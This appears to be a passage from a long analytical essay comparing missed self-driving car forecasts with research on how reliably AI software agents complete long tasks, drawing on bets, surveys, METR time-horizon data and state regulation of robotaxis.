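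He disputes that experts were wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he had talked to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. If the people he talked to were typical, most informed people in 2016 did not believe the dates in the headlines.

This is one man's memory of conversations seven years earlier. The bets are firmer evidence, because each person who accepted one risked money on the chance being below half. The bets don't show how far below, since someone who put the chance at 45% would have accepted, as would someone who put it at 5%.

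The dozen bets are also only one test, because a single event settled them all. If one forecaster had said 30% and another 60%, they would have given the actual outcome a 70% and a 40% chance, so the result would favour the first by a factor of only 1.75. Christiano thinks that he should have said 30 to 40%, given that he had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

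When a reader asked for a new forecast, he gave a median of about two and a half years, or about January 2026, for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. He had first posted two years, then raised the figure within a minute. He warned that he knew only what companies had announced.

His median was close, at most about nine months too early. If a service open only to invited riders counts, the tenth city came in about March 2026, counting Zoox's service in Las Vegas. If anyone must be able to hail a car, Waymo's openings put the tenth between August and October. The exact month depends partly on whether San Jose and Mesa count separately, since both are among the fifty largest cities but Waymo serves them as part of the Bay Area and Phoenix. Some of his original bets required a service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, and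 his median for that was early 2027.

### A sceptic's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he says many readers thought him very pessimistic in 2018. He now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall, though that judgment also covers his predictions about electric cars and spaceflight.

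| Predicted in January 2018 | No earlier than | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | October 2020, if Phoenix's suburbs count |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | About March 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 |
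| Driverless taxis on all streets in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

The outcomes in the table use looser tests than Brooks does. His ten-city prediction required cars that people could also drive themselves, which rules out today's robotaxis. He also refuses to call a service driverless if remote staff help the cars. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" his fourth prediction, eight years early, but doesn't mark the prediction as wrong. It was wrong if services with remote assistance count as driverless.

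A "no earlier than" forecast is also easy to get right. It fails only if the event comes early, so someone who gave 2100 as the date for every event would have a perfect score for decades. Brooks deserves credit for his ten-cities forecast because the year he gave was close. He seems to have expected taxis with fixed stops to spread across the country before a door-to-door taxi worked anywhere, but Waymo's door-to-door service came first.

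His latest remarks about Tesla already look too pessimistic. In January 2026 he wrote that the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi with no steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". Eight months later it was carrying passengers, though on a small scale.

Brooks still did far better than the executives. He keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives at major companies had made by 2017. Eighteen have come due, and by his count none has come true, even late. His strict definition of driverless makes the count harsher, but it doesn't explain all 18 misses.

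### Trucks, essays and code

AI researchers had less commercial interest in their forecasts than car executives did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May–June 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time, and the survey team fitted a curve to each set of points and averaged the curves. The average curve for truck driving reached 50% in 2027. Researchers who had studied in Asia or North America put the 50% point a little over ten years away, and those who had studied in Europe about thirteen.

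The question was when machines could feasibly do the job, not when trucking companies would adopt them. Even so, the researchers' median date was about six years later than the ones BMW, Ford and Foxx gave in the same year. That date hasn't passed, but it will probably be too early, because Aurora's trucks cover only certain routes, while human truck drivers work on every kind of road. A median should be too early about half the time, though, so a miss of a few years would be only weak evidence that the group forecast badly.

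A 2019 survey shows similar caution. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 18 researchers answered one version of a question about autonomous vehicles, and their median estimate was that the chance would reach just 10% in five years.

The 2016 respondents were too cautious about writing. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing high-school essays better than people by 2026, but chatbots could write good ones by about 2023. Their equivalent date for translation, 2024, was roughly right. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, who gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Coding systems could probably do this by 2026.

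The same community was probably a few years too optimistic about trucks and about three years too pessimistic about essays. The questions may explain part of the difference, because trucking is a whole occupation and writing an essay is a single task. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and even odds that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Wording affected other answers too. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of human-level AI put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away.

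Their forecasts for AI as a whole did not get later as the carmakers missed deadlines. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks included in both and later for the other 11. The date by which they gave AI an even chance of being able to do all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047.

In 2022 the AI researchers Barnett and Besiroglu bet against rapid progress and made a mistake similar to the one about essays. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by January 2026. The milestones included high scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher, and a far more reliable Tesla. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, more than two years before the deadline. Barnett had relied on other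 people's descriptions of the mathematics test, and when he later read the problems himself, he found many of them simple.

During the discussion, one of them wrote that he would be "genuinely baffled" if general AI were imminent while there were still no good self-driving cars, dishwashing robots or AI that could solve maths word problems. Within two years AI had become good at the word problems, while the cars and the robots lagged. He had treated the three as signs of the same underlying progress, but progress in one turned out to be a poor guide to progress in the others.

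### Bets on a car that drives anywhere

The Tesla milestone in that offer is one of the best-written tests of self-driving. It requires fewer than one "major mistake" per 100,000 miles. A major mistake is one that a human has to correct to keep the car from crashing, grossly breaking a traffic law, endangering someone's life or failing to reach its destination.

The figures must include mistakes that a supervising driver caught. Tesla's published crash rates omit these, which is their main fault. The figures must also cover the full range of weather and road conditions that people drive in, and the car must in principle be able to travel between any two legal locations in the United States. Tesla has published no figures that meet these requirements.

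John Carmack and Jeff Atwood, two well-known programmers, made a simpler bet in 2022. Carmack bet $10,000, for charity, that Level 5 cars would be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030, and Atwood bet against him. The terms could cause a dispute, because a taxi that works well in fifty major cities and nowhere else is still Level 4. A literal reading favours Atwood, since Carmack could lose even if most Americans can hail a driverless car by then.

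Specialists had long expected Level 5 to arrive much later than Level 4. *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, a systematic review by Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, collected forecasts from research papers and official reports. The median optimistic forecast was that people could buy or use Level 4 cars in 5 years and Level 5 cars in 13. For a later study, *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*, Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven European specialists in mid-2023. Five were more pessimistic and thought Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050.

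### Published dates, with and without Tesla

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the research papers and official reports with 36 industry forecasts from press releases and news stories. The median predicted wait was six years in the papers and reports and four in the industry forecasts. They concluded that none of the deployment dates had been met by September 2022.

The review is slightly too harsh, because it marks as missed a prediction that Waymo's Phoenix service met. In 2015 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, predicted that self-driving cars would be available in pre-defined areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford.

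Tesla's forecasts account for much of the gap between the two groups. They make up six of the 36 industry forecasts, and none predicted a wait of more than two years. Without them, the industry's median wait rises from four years to five, one year shorter than the researchers'. The median was 1.5 years in the review's category for when the technology would be ready, but four of the six forecasts there were Tesla's. But 17 of the other 30 industry forecasts had also missed their dates by September 2022.

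Agrawal and colleagues admit that their industry sample may be biased, since there were too many company forecasts to search exhaustively. For their academic sample, they found 100 articles that gave dates for self-driving cars, but most repeated someone else's forecast. Tracing the citations led them to only 43 sources with forecasts of their own, so the apparent agreement in the literature came partly from copying.

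The researchers did worst at forecasting how widely people would use the cars. Most of the forecasts of fleet size put self-driving cars at about 10 to 25% of all vehicles by 2030. One 2017 forecast had them providing 95% of travel by 2031. America has roughly 260 million cars, so even 10% would be 26 million. Waymo and Tesla together have about 6,000 robotaxis, and that number would have to grow more than 4,000 times over in the four years left.

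Most of these forecasts have not formally failed yet, but it is hard to see how they could come true. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* gives reasons to doubt the optimists' belief that self-driving cars will displace most human driving by 2030. According to TRB's *Realistic Timing Estimates for Automated Vehicle Implementation*, one reason for the error is that most studies of self-driving cars' effects assumed the cars would become the dominant form of transport and went straight to the consequences.

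Duboz and colleagues found that studies published before 2019 were more optimistic about Levels 4 and 5 than later ones. Their own interviewees expected Level 4 in Europe between 2030 and 2040, though Waymo and Cruise were already carrying passengers in America. European law partly justified this caution, since only Germany and France allowed such services.

People in the industry have also kept moving their dates back. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* describes the consultancy's surveys of industry decision makers in 2021 and 2023. In its next survey, the expected dates slipped by another one to two years for most uses, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*. Respondents now expect robotaxis at scale worldwide in 2030 instead of 2029, and commercially viable driverless trucks in 2032 instead of 2031. If they are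 right about trucks, the AI researchers' 2016 forecast was about five years too early.

### What remains without the loudest forecasts

Quoting only the boldest forecasts can make an unbiased group look badly wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 experts each give an honest date, and the dates scatter around the true one in a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. The group is right on average. But if journalists quote only the three earliest dates, those forecasts will be nearly seven years too early on average.

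Retelling can also make a forecast bolder. Agrawal and colleagues list a 2014 Google forecast that self-driving cars would be "ubiquitous" by 2019. It comes from Chris Urmson's remark about his son's driving licence, but in 2015 Urmson presented that remark only as his team's goal.

Sober forecasts attracted less attention. In 2017 McKinsey wrote that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, and they did, in Phoenix. Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* later called the passage "remarkably prescient". The forecast was safer to make and less interesting to print because it said only that such vehicles would appear.

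Selection explains a good deal of the apparent failure, but a real error remains. In 2016, the median forecast from research papers was that self-driving cars would be on the market in 2022. That was two years too late for service in one city and about four years too early for service in ten. Christiano, who was more optimistic than almost everyone he asked, was nearly three years too early for ten cities. Informed people who weren't selling anything were therefore off by a few years about when driverless taxis would start working, and some were too pessimistic.

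They were much further off about how fast the cars would spread. The forecasts that self-driving cars would make up at least a tenth of the fleet by 2030 came largely from researchers and analysts, so executives weren't solely to blame. Even this group was somewhat self-selected, because researchers who expected the cars to stay rare had little reason to write papers about their effects on cities and jobs.

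## Do software systems show the same gap between demonstration and reliability?

Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who went on to lead Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto, California, in one of Google's self-driving cars. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he cited the long wait that followed to argue that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, will also take much longer than their demonstrations suggest. If he is right, the missed dates for cars are evidence about AI in general.

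### The argument for a general lesson

Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". In his experience, each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last. By his rough count, his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years and had more to go.

He limits the argument to work in which failures can do serious damage, but thinks this includes a lot of software. A crash in a hobbyist's program does little harm, but a mistake in a company's production code can expose hundreds of millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he considers the possible damage "almost unbounded". He also points out that programming covers a much wider range of problems than driving, which is one job among thousands.

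Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained why people keep making this mistake. Her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites several of the missed forecasts, including one of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk she gave under the same title as her paper. One fallacy is to treat success in a narrow domain as progress towards general intelligence, and another is to assume that whatever people find easy must be easy for a machine. Describing a program as "reading" a text can also lead people to believe that it reads as a person does, and the word "driving" can mislead them in the same way.

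In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to turn new methods into dependable products and people have to reorganise their work around them. Self-driving is one of their examples. Developers need experience on real roads to make the cars safer, but they can't gather it faster than safety allows.

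*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used self-driving to support the much stronger conclusion in its title. It cited Uber's and Lyft's exits from self-driving development, arguing that nobody was better placed to predict success than the companies and their investors. That evidence looks much weaker now that Waymo serves 15 cities. Uber and Lyft knew a lot about their own prospects, but their exits revealed little about Waymo's.

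All these arguments suggest that software agents will complete impressive tasks long before they can do so reliably. An outside organisation measures something close to this gap in AI developers' systems, which none did for the self-driving companies of 2016.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has a suite of 228 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid skilled people to do most of these tasks and timed their work. It runs each AI model on each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person, so a horizon measures how hard a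 task the AI can do, not how long it can run unattended.

METR calculates both horizons from one curve. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h divided by 4^(1/β).

| Model, from the AI company Anthropic | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
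| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 12 hours | Just over 1 hour | About 11 |

The figures are rough. On METR's original, smaller task suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 42-minute figure comes from a METR researcher's reply to a forum post, and he wasn't certain it was for Opus 4.5.

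Still, Opus 4.6 shows a clear gap. It can do half of the tasks that take a person a day and a half of work, but it fails about one in five of those that take an hour.

The gap may not be widening, even though the table suggests it is. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and because METR's curve has only two parameters, a few such failures flatten the whole curve. That lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested the effect by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had solved every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, and the ratio between them returned to about four. This supports the optimists less than it seems to, because Karpathy is warning about these occasional failures at trivial tasks.

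Analysts also disagree about the 80% figures. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argues that they are about ten times too high. His model gives about 5 minutes where METR has 42, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower average success more than the easy ones raise it. METR's staff answered that their curve already reflects this variation because they fit it to every task, hard or easy. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

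### Ord's constant failure rate

An 80% success rate is still far below what a company needs before it stops checking the work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, proposed a way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. He assumed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This would happen if a long task were a series of small steps and one bad step ruined the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

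If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/T). Setting this equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives

t = T × ln(p) / ln(1/2)

Kalra and Paddock used the same decay curve for test miles. If T is the 50% horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of T/69. The table uses 12 hours for T.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
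| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

An agent that succeeds at day-long tasks half the time would therefore be 99% reliable only on ten-minute tasks. Ord also calculated that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, should take about two years. Each nine makes the tasks an agent can handle ten times shorter, so their length must double about 3.3 times to recover, and it was then doubling about every seven months. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years at Tesla is about the same pace, but this may be a coincidence because he and Ord were measuring different things.

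### How well the model fits

The formula did reasonably well on the data Ord had. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR measured 15. Ord judged that it fitted METR's success rates about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. It does much worse on Opus 4.6, predicting an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, while METR measured just over 1 hour.

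In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

When κ equals 1, this is Ord's model, which has a constant failure rate. When κ is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Two weeks later, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

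If the failure rate falls during a task, success is more likely on very long tasks, but high reliability is harder to reach because more of the failures come early. With κ at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of 37 seconds, compared with ten minutes under a constant failure rate. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well. They nearly agree between 20% and 80% success, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, and he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

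Hamilton's κ may not describe what happens within a task. If every task had a constant failure rate but some kinds were harder per minute than others, the long tasks that an agent completes would mostly be of the easier kinds, and the combined curve would look as if the failure rate fell with time. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no such curve can rule it out, so he looked at whether repeated runs of the same task succeed or fail together. He found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task, and some evidence from five leading models that they rise. Although this is a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and its results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, it is enough to leave open whether failure rates fall within a task.

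When GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, repeatedly attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of completing each task. A company that finds out which tasks the model always completes may already have a dependable tool for them, much as Waymo got dependable driving by choosing where its cars go.

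Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring one would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Shortening the task may not help much either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. If so, a model that isn't reliable enough on half-hour tasks probably isn't on five-minute tasks, and Ord's conversion from 12 hours to ten minutes is best read as an illustration.

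### Faster than forecast

Software systems, however, have improved faster than the earlier trend predicted. In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had just reached 59 minutes, so the trend predicted a little over 3 hours for the best model a year later. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Excluding the tasks METR has published lowers that figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, still more than double the forecast. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, and warned that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

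While robotaxis were arriving later than forecast, software progressed faster than a careful extrapolation had predicted. Barnett and Besiroglu's bet against rapid progress had failed in the same way.

The 80% horizon has also grown quickly, though perhaps not as quickly as the 50% horizon. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, a span of about a year, the 80% horizon grew a little over fourfold, while the 50% horizon grew twelvefold. Some of that difference comes from the flattened curve. METR expects horizons above 80% reliability to follow a similar trend but has no measurements to confirm this.

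People are also less reliable at these tasks than they are at driving. In METR's original data, the people it hired succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so an agent can match a programmer with a much lower success rate than a car needs to match a driver. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, measures the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers, and finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months. This comparison probably makes the models look better than they are, because METR says its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

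Mitchell's point about easy and hard tasks helps to explain why software moved faster. Machines can struggle with tasks that people find easy, such as judging whether a pedestrian will step out, but they can also easily do some that people find hard, such as writing a program. Her argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on human intuition, but not to expect every forecast to be too early.

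Karpathy's view of coding agents changed soon after the interview. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy described them as only "kind of helpful" until a turning point in December 2025, and has since said he has "never felt more behind as a programmer".

METR's results are still closer to a demonstration than to daily work. Like the desert races, the tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance drops substantially when it judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. AI companies also train their models heavily on problems that a computer can mark. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. These are good reasons to doubt that a company can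 hand over 12-hour jobs to a model with a 12-hour horizon, but weaker reasons to doubt the growth in horizons, because most of them applied to earlier models too.

### Which steps of the inference hold

Karpathy's distrust of demonstrations applies fully to software, because the statistics behind it aren't specific to cars. Under the formula Kalra and Paddock used, a system must complete about 300 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100. A video of an agent building a website shows one attempt, and the company that published it may have chosen it from several.

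The claim that a system is of little use until it has many nines of reliability holds only for some software. Suppose a job takes a person h hours, checking an agent's attempt takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed job, delegating takes c + (1 − p)h hours of their time on average, which is less than h whenever p is greater than c/h. For a four-hour job that takes half an hour to check, an agent that succeeds half the time cuts the average to two and a half hours.

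A supervisor can check a car's driving only by watching the whole trip, so c equals h and the supervisor saves no time at any success rate. Some software work is similarly slow to check. Code with a security hole can pass every test, and finding the hole may take longer than writing the code did. METR's researchers estimate that some work of this kind needs a success rate of 98% or more.

The last step of the argument, from a march of nines to a decade of waiting, is the weakest. Karpathy says each nine takes the same amount of work, but how long that work takes depends on how fast the field is moving. The table shows how many years would pass between the first model to succeed at a given task half the time and the first to meet a higher standard on it. The faster doubling time is the one METR measured for models released since 2023.

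| Required success rate | Constant failure rate, horizon doubles every 131 days | Constant failure rate, horizon doubles every 7 months | Hamilton's curve with κ = 0.6, horizon doubles every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.2 years | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 3.4 years | 5.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 99.999% | 5.8 years | 9.4 years | 9.6 years |

A decade is a plausible estimate for work that needs 99.999% reliability per task, but much too long for work that needs 99%. All the figures assume that horizons keep growing at a steady rate, and General Motors made the mistake of extrapolating a steady rate in 2017. If software agents face a heavy tail of rare failures, as cars did, the higher levels of reliability could take longer to reach than the table suggests.

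In another objection to Karpathy, Patel argued that much of the time spent on self-driving went into perception and common sense, which today's general models already have to some degree. He suggested that moving an agent into a new kind of work might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure he agreed, because these models still make many mistakes. But he granted that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", and that industry should therefore adopt software agents much faster than it adopted self-driving cars.

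## Which feature of driving made it slow?

Karpathy's remark about bits suggests that self-driving cars were delayed because, unlike chatbots, they have to act in the physical world. Others blame regulators, lawyers, or investors who ran out of patience. If any one of these was the main cause, service should have come early wherever that obstacle was missing.

### Early permission, late service

Florida removed the legal obstacle to driverless cars more than nine years before Waymo made its first driverless trips in Miami, in November 2025. The state's legislators voted unanimously in March 2016 to allow cars on public roads with nobody behind the wheel, and the law took effect that July, according to a law journal article, *Florida's Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2017). Ford promised its 2021 robotaxi the following month. In 2019 legislators voted, again unanimously, to let fully autonomous cars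 operate without a licensed human operator and to bar local governments from adding their own taxes, fees or rules, according to the Florida Senate's summary of the act, *CS/HB 311*.

| State | When it allowed cars with nobody at the wheel | First driverless taxi service for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Never barred them; set terms in March 2018 | October 2020 (Waymo, Phoenix area) |
| California | April 2018, for tests | June 2022 (Cruise, San Francisco) |
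| Texas | 2017 | December 2022 (Cruise, Austin) |
| Florida | July 2016 | 2026 (Waymo, Miami) |
| New York | Not yet | None |

Arizona's lenient rules may have helped it get the first service. When Uber moved test cars there in December 2016, the Arizona Department of Transportation promoted the fact that companies needed no special permits (*Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona*, 2016). Under a March 2018 order, a company that wanted to run cars with nobody aboard had to confirm to the state in writing that the cars met its requirements, according to the US energy department's Alternative Fuels Data Center. Legislators put much of that order into statute only in 2021, when Waymo's service was already running, as the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* records.

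But Phoenix also has wide streets and good weather, so nobody can say how much of its lead came from the law. Arizona's leniency also had a downside. Fifteen months after the state welcomed Uber, one of the company's cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, and Uber stopped testing on public roads for most of a year.

California was much slower to give permission. The state's DMV published draft rules in December 2015, revised them repeatedly, and began approving driverless tests in April 2018. Companies then needed separate approval to charge passengers. Cruise applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in November 2021 and was approved seven months later. Waymo applied in December 2022 and was approved eight months later.

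These waits probably delayed Waymo by about a year. It began driverless tests in Arizona five months before California would have approved any, and later spent those eight months unable to charge for rides in San Francisco. The law can't explain the nearly four years in between, when California accepted applications for driverless tests but Waymo had not yet made a driverless trip in San Francisco.

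California nevertheless became Waymo's largest market. According to Bloomberg estimates reproduced by Herger, Waymo has more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and a little over 700 in all the Texas and Florida cities combined. Waymo evidently preferred a city with many customers, close to its engineers, to places with more lenient rules.

Regulation alone doesn't explain the delay in driverless trucks either. Texas has explicitly allowed vehicles without a human operator on its highways since 2017, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Current Texas laws*, but Aurora began hauling freight there without a driver only eight years later. California approved rules for heavy driverless trucks in April 2026, so its ban could have held up a truck like Aurora's for at most about a year after the technology was working.

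Driverless taxis were already running in Texas before 28 May 2026, when the state began requiring companies to obtain authorisation. Under the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an applicant acknowledges that its vehicles are insured and can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely after a failure. The authorisation is free and never expires, though the department can revoke it.

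In New York, by contrast, the law now stops a company that wants to start. Drivers there must keep at least one hand on the wheel whenever the car is moving (FindLaw, *VAT § 1226. Control of steering mechanism*). In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to let robotaxi companies apply for permits outside New York City, because too few legislators supported it. *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (Newsmax, 2026, relaying Bloomberg) reports that groups representing taxi and ride-hail drivers had opposed it over jobs as well as safety. Waymo had a permit to test up to eight cars in the city with safety drivers. According to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026), the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions had together kept its robotaxis out by June. In September a new group backed by Waymo began campaigning to change the state's rules (Jefferson,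 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

New York's law greatly affects how many Americans can take a driverless taxi, because more than eight million people live in New York City, compared with 11.3 million in all of Waymo's service areas. The law doesn't explain the missed target dates between 2018 and 2021, when no company was offering driverless rides in Florida or Texas either.

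Federal law has delayed some unusual vehicles. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so the company needed an exemption from federal safety standards before it could charge for rides. It got one on 30 July 2026, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Waiting for the exemption delayed paid service in Las Vegas by less than a year. Waymo avoided the problem by using cars with steering wheels.

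### Who pays when the car crashes

Unclear liability could have deterred companies even where driverless cars were legal. Traffic law is written for human drivers, and a company might not want to go to court to find out who legally counts as the driver of a driverless car.

Texas and Florida decided early who counts as the operator of a driverless car. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* makes the owner of the automated system the operator under traffic law, whether or not anyone is aboard. Florida's 2019 act treats the system itself as the operator and required $1 million of primary liability insurance, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Florida Opens Its Roads to Driverless Vehicles*. Neither state settled every question about compensation after a crash. But the public waited another five years or more for a driverless taxi in either state, which suggests that legal uncertainty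 was not the main cause of the delay.

Some of the newest rules are responses to failures. In 2026 California enacted penalties for companies whose cars block ambulances or fire engines for more than 30 minutes during an emergency. From July 2028, the law will also require companies to have staff whom emergency workers can reach on site, and remote drivers who are licensed and based in the US. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* connects the law to the San Francisco blackout and to a Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin. It would be misleading to treat such a law as a purely legal obstacle, since better driving would have made it unnecessary.

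### Money ran short after the dates had slipped

The Conversation reports that Waymo lost $4.8 billion in 2020 and $5.2 billion in 2021. Those figures are close to Alphabet's losses on all its smaller ventures combined, so Waymo itself probably lost less, but few companies could have afforded even that.

A shortage of money can't have caused the first missed dates, because money was plentiful when the software first turned out not to be ready, and investors left afterwards. Ford and General Motors backed away from their promises in 2019, well before Uber gave up its self-driving division and Argo AI closed. Waymo was also late, even though Alphabet kept funding it.

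The price of the cars doesn't explain the delay either. In early 2021 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, compared the cost of a fully equipped car to a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which press reports put at around $180,000. At 18 rides a day for five years, a car would give about 33,000 rides and cost about $5.50 a ride. A human driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two rides an hour costs $10 a ride. The comparison leaves out remote staff, depots and engineers, but the price of the car alone does not make the business impossible.

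Tesla is a better test of whether hardware costs held the industry back. It had sold huge numbers of ordinary cars with cameras and computers that it said were enough for full self-driving, so it could have started a robotaxi fleet without buying expensive sensors. If hardware costs had been holding companies back, Tesla should have been early, but it began rides without an employee aboard in January 2026, more than five years after Waymo.

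Money still matters because a company must pay for both sensors and wages while its robotaxis need safety drivers, so every extra car increases its losses. Once the cars can drive without them, adding cars can reduce the loss on each ride. How long investors stay patient therefore depends largely on when the software becomes reliable enough to drive alone. In 2022, a year after most Lyft rides were supposed to be in self-driving cars, John Zimmer said the technology would not replace drivers for at least a decade.

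### Mines, warehouses, homes and hospitals

The largest driverless vehicles in the world are haul trucks, which have been working in mines since 2008. That year Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy machinery, began running them commercially at a copper mine in Chile, and the mining company Rio Tinto introduced them at an iron ore mine in Western Australia. One of these trucks can carry around 300 tonnes and would easily crush a car. By 2024 Komatsu and its American rival Caterpillar had each deployed roughly 700.

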